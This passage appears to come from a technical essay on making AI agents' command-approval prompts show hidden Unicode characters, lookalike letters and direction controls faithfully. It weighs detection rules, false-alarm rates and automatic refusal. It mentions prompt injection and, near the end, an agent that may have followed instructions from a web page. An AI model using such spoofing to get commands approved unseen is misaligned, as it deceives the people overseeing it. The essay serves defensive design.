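| Normalise | Cyrillic с, a, f, zero width space, e, accent | c, a, f, e, accent |
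| Remove hidden characters | Cyrillic с, a, f, e, accent | c, a, f, e, accent |
| Replace with prototypes | c, a, f, e, accent | c, a, f, e, accent |
| Normalise again | No change | No change |

The two names have the same skeleton but are stored differently, so the prompt should warn the user. The three-step version would normally leave the zero width space in the first name and find no match. The code in *confusable detection.rs*, from a Rust library, normalises, replaces and normalises again, without removing anything, so developers who build a prompt on it would have to handle hidden characters separately.

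A single character can also match a sequence of characters. The prototype of "œ" is "o" followed by "e", so software that compares two words letter by letter will miss some matches that comparing their skeletons would find.

Skeletons are only for comparison, so the user should never see or approve them. A saved skeleton may not match one computed with a later version of Unicode, because the Consortium keeps revising the data. The comparison by Suzuki and colleagues showed that the data are also incomplete. Unicode 18.0 brings corrections and additions from what the Consortium calls a large backlog of public contributions.

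### Choosing what to compare a name with

A skeleton match requires two names, so the software needs a list of names that the user might have expected. The Unicode Consortium's UTS 55 describes three options for programming tools. A simple editor compares the names within one file, a better one compares names across a project, and a compiler can compare only the names available at that point in the program. The third option avoids many false alarms but takes the most work.

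For an approval prompt, a useful list to check names against would include the installed programs, the files in the current project, the websites the user has approved before and the words of the user's instruction. A forged name that resembles nothing on the list, such as the forged address of a site the user has never visited, would produce no warning.

The software can also check whether a word mixes alphabets, without needing a list. UTS 39 assigns each character the set of scripts (writing systems) in which it occurs. If the characters in a word have no script in common, the word is mixed. For example, "paypal" with two Cyrillic letters is mixed. Digits and most punctuation belong to all scripts, so they don't affect the result.

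But many legitimate names also mix scripts. A Russian programmer might call something "HTTPЗапрос", meaning "HTTP request". The Consortium therefore recommends first dividing a name into its visible parts, here "HTTP" and "Запрос", and checking each one. A mixed part is suspicious only if it could pass for a word in a single script. The Russian word "Строка" with a Latin "a" at the end is suspicious because it looks entirely Cyrillic, while "Δt" needs no warning because readers can see that it combines Greek and Latin.

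These rules are for names in programs, and they don't split names at full stops. Shell commands often contain file names such as "отчёт.txt", a Russian word with a Latin-script extension, so an approval prompt should also split names at full stops and slashes.

The mixed-script test misses words written entirely in the wrong alphabet. For example, "scope" can be spelled in Cyrillic letters that look the same as the English ones. Only a comparison with the expected name catches that, so the prompt needs both tests.

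### Why deleting unusual characters fails

Removing all hidden characters is a poor substitute for labeling them. If the software removes them only from the display, the user sees a clean command while the shell runs the original, which is the problem a faithful display should fix. If it also removes them from the command, the screen and the shell agree, but the command may no longer do what anybody wanted.

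In the Unicode Consortium's example, the Persian word for "update" contains a zero width non-joiner, an invisible character that keeps two letters from connecting. Without it, the word becomes the name Behrooz. A command to open a folder called "update" would then look for a folder named after a person. UTS 39 has further examples:

- In another Persian word, the same character makes the difference between "names of" and "a letter".
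- The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without it.
- In Sinhala, "Sri Lanka" needs a zero width joiner, which has the opposite function. If software removes it, the first part of the name takes on an unacceptable shape.

Emoji depend on variation selectors too, and on tag characters, which spell out the region in certain flags.

Software can tell many legitimate uses of invisible characters from suspicious ones by looking at the neighbouring characters. UTS 39 allows a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian. Latin letters in ordinary fonts don't connect, so a non-joiner in the middle of `date` has no legitimate function. The rule is imperfect because most of the sequences it allows in Tamil look the same with and without the hidden character.

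Freytag, Davis and Scherer proposed a more general rule to the Consortium in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (March 2026). Outside groups had suggested using variation selectors to carry invisible data in plain text, and the proposal mentions spoofing and prompt injection as risks. It defines "misplaced" hidden characters, such as a variation selector with no character to modify, a tag character outside a valid emoji, or the same joiner twice in a row. Under the proposed rule, programs should draw these as a missing glyph, usually an empty box, instead of ignoring them.

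The Consortium's notes on the Unicode 18.0 beta list clearer text on variation sequences and related changes to the security passage, but they don't state whether those changes include this rule. Even if they do, the rule wouldn't be enough for an approval prompt, because the proposed list doesn't include a single zero width space between two Latin letters. A program could follow the rule and still show the altered `date` as an ordinary one.

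### The cost of false alarms

The simplest warning would highlight every character that resembles an English letter. The Unicode Consortium calls this "ill-advised", because ordinary Russian or Greek text is full of such characters. Users of those languages would have to switch the warning off, although they are the people most likely to mix up two alphabets by accident.

English-only commands can cause false alarms too. `ls -1` lists one file per line and `ls -l` lists files with details. These common commands have the same skeleton because the prototype of the digit 1 is the letter "l". If a prompt warned about either command, users would learn to ignore the warning. Fonts for programmers usually make the two characters easy to tell apart, and the Consortium suggests using font-specific data when the software can detect which font is in use, but a program in a terminal often can't.

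The share of warnings that are justified depends on three quantities. If p is the share of prompts with a real forgery, d the share of forgeries that trigger the warning and f the share of harmless prompts that trigger it, then:

share of warnings justified = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 contains a forgery and the software catches every one. If it also flags 2% of harmless prompts, only about one warning in 200 is justified. If better rules reduce that rate to 0.05%, about one warning in six is justified. These values are invented, but real forgeries are probably rare enough that most warnings would be false alarms, as they were in GitHub's search for direction controls.

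It helps to separate labels, which describe the text, from warnings, which interrupt the user. Labels can be small, like the dots that a word processor shows for spaces. The Consortium recommends unobtrusive symbols for hidden characters that occur often, and more prominent ones for the rarer direction controls that affect a whole stretch of text. For direction controls, it prefers a standard abbreviation to the code point, which few people can read. A warning should appear only when the software has found a specific problem, such as a name that has the same skeleton as a project file's name but a different spelling.

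### What existing programs show

UTS 55 describes how several products handled these characters at the beginning of 2024:

| Product | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Notepad | Draws a thin vertical bar for a non-joiner, adds an x for a joiner, and uses small arrows for simple direction marks |
| Visual Studio Code | Outlines characters that have a variation selector and, since version 1.66, keeps the parts of a line in a fixed order |
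| Rust compiler | Warns about confusable names within a package and about names with unusual characters |

Boucher and Anderson tested Visual Studio Code before version 1.66 introduced the fixed order, so their result doesn't show how a current version behaves. The Rust compiler has a small gap because it doesn't account for right-to-left text when it compares names.

Some of these displays are optional settings. ISO/IEC JTC1/SC22/WG23 advises programmers to use only editors that can reveal hidden control characters, and to make sure the setting is on. This is reasonable advice for people choosing an editor, but users of approval prompts have usually chosen the agent for other reasons and may not know the setting exists, so the labels should be on by default.

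Like the Trojan Source repairs and the browsers' address filters, these protections don't apply to an approval prompt that another program displays. Anthropic's documentation shows Claude Code's prompt with the model's description and the command on separate lines. To check how the installed version displays hidden characters, lookalikes and long commands, an evaluator should test it with harmless strings like those in the earlier comparison of stored text and screenshots, and repeat the test after updates.

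### Getting the visible text read

A faithful display raises the first of the four probabilities, the chance that the command is on the screen. It may also raise the others, since two numbered lines are easier to read than one line with a semicolon. But a label won't help a user who approves by reflex without looking at it.

Earlier experiments give mixed evidence on how much a better display helps. In Althobaiti's study, people judged links far more accurately with a full report than with only the domain name highlighted. But in Reynolds's study, most people still failed to highlight the correct part of simplified addresses, and in *Are You Sure?*, people left most problems unreported even when alerts interrupted them.

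Althobaiti's result suggests that a mark should come with an explanation. A red "a" only shows that something is unusual. A better message would identify the problem and give the user something to compare the name with, such as "The a in this name is a Cyrillic letter. Your project has a file with the same name in Latin letters."

The prompt can also require an action that depends on reading the commands, such as selecting the correct number that will run. It should require this only when the software has found something specific, to limit delay and habituation. The experiment with Android apps showed that changing a warning's appearance can also help, but the commands should stay in the same place so that users know where to look.

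None of these experiments involved labels for hidden characters in shell commands. Researchers could use the test described in the previous section to compare an ordinary prompt with a faithful one, with the same commands in both.

### When to refuse the command instead

Refusing a command automatically, without asking the user, makes sense when a character in it has almost no legitimate use in that position, a person couldn't judge it any better than the software, and the agent can easily rewrite the command without it. The harness tells the model why it refused the command, and the agent loses a few seconds. A false alarm is therefore much less disruptive than it would be in a prompt, because nobody has to read it.

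| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Hidden character in the name of a program | Refuse |
| Program name that contains a letter from another script and otherwise matches an installed program | Refuse |
| Stored bytes that don't form valid text | Refuse |
| Command too complex to split reliably, or too long to show | Refuse and ask the agent for shorter, simpler commands |
| File name that resembles another file in the project | Show both names and warn |
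| Direction control inside quoted text | Label it and keep its effect inside the quotation marks |
| Persian file name with a joiner in its usual place | Show it normally, with at most a small symbol |

Invalid bytes are a high priority because no display can represent them faithfully. Programs usually replace them with a standard substitute, often a question mark in a diamond, so two different commands could look identical to the user.

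Direction controls are a harder case. The Unicode Consortium argues against forbidding them in source code, partly because people who write in Arabic or Hebrew need them and partly because a ban wouldn't stop every deception. One of its examples uses only ordinary Hebrew letters to make a loop that never runs look as if it runs through the alphabet. These are good reasons to allow direction controls in quoted text, but weak reasons to allow them in a program's name.

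The fourth row differs from Claude Code's documented behaviour, which is to ask the user when a command is very long or can't be fully parsed. Sending such a command back to the agent seems better in most cases, since the user is even less likely than the software to be able to analyse it. But some tasks need a complicated command, and the harness may have to ask the user after one or two failed attempts. The prompt should then state plainly that the software couldn't analyse the command.

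Automatic refusal is subject to the prevalence paradox because it makes dangerous commands rarer among the remaining prompts. It can still reduce the total number that get through. If ten dangerous commands reach users who stop 30% of them, seven get through. If the software refuses eight of the ten and users stop only 10% of the remaining two, an average of 1.8 get through.

The user should still learn about a refusal, for example from the session log or a short notice. A Cyrillic letter in a program's name may be a sign that the agent has followed instructions from a web page, so she may want to stop the whole session.
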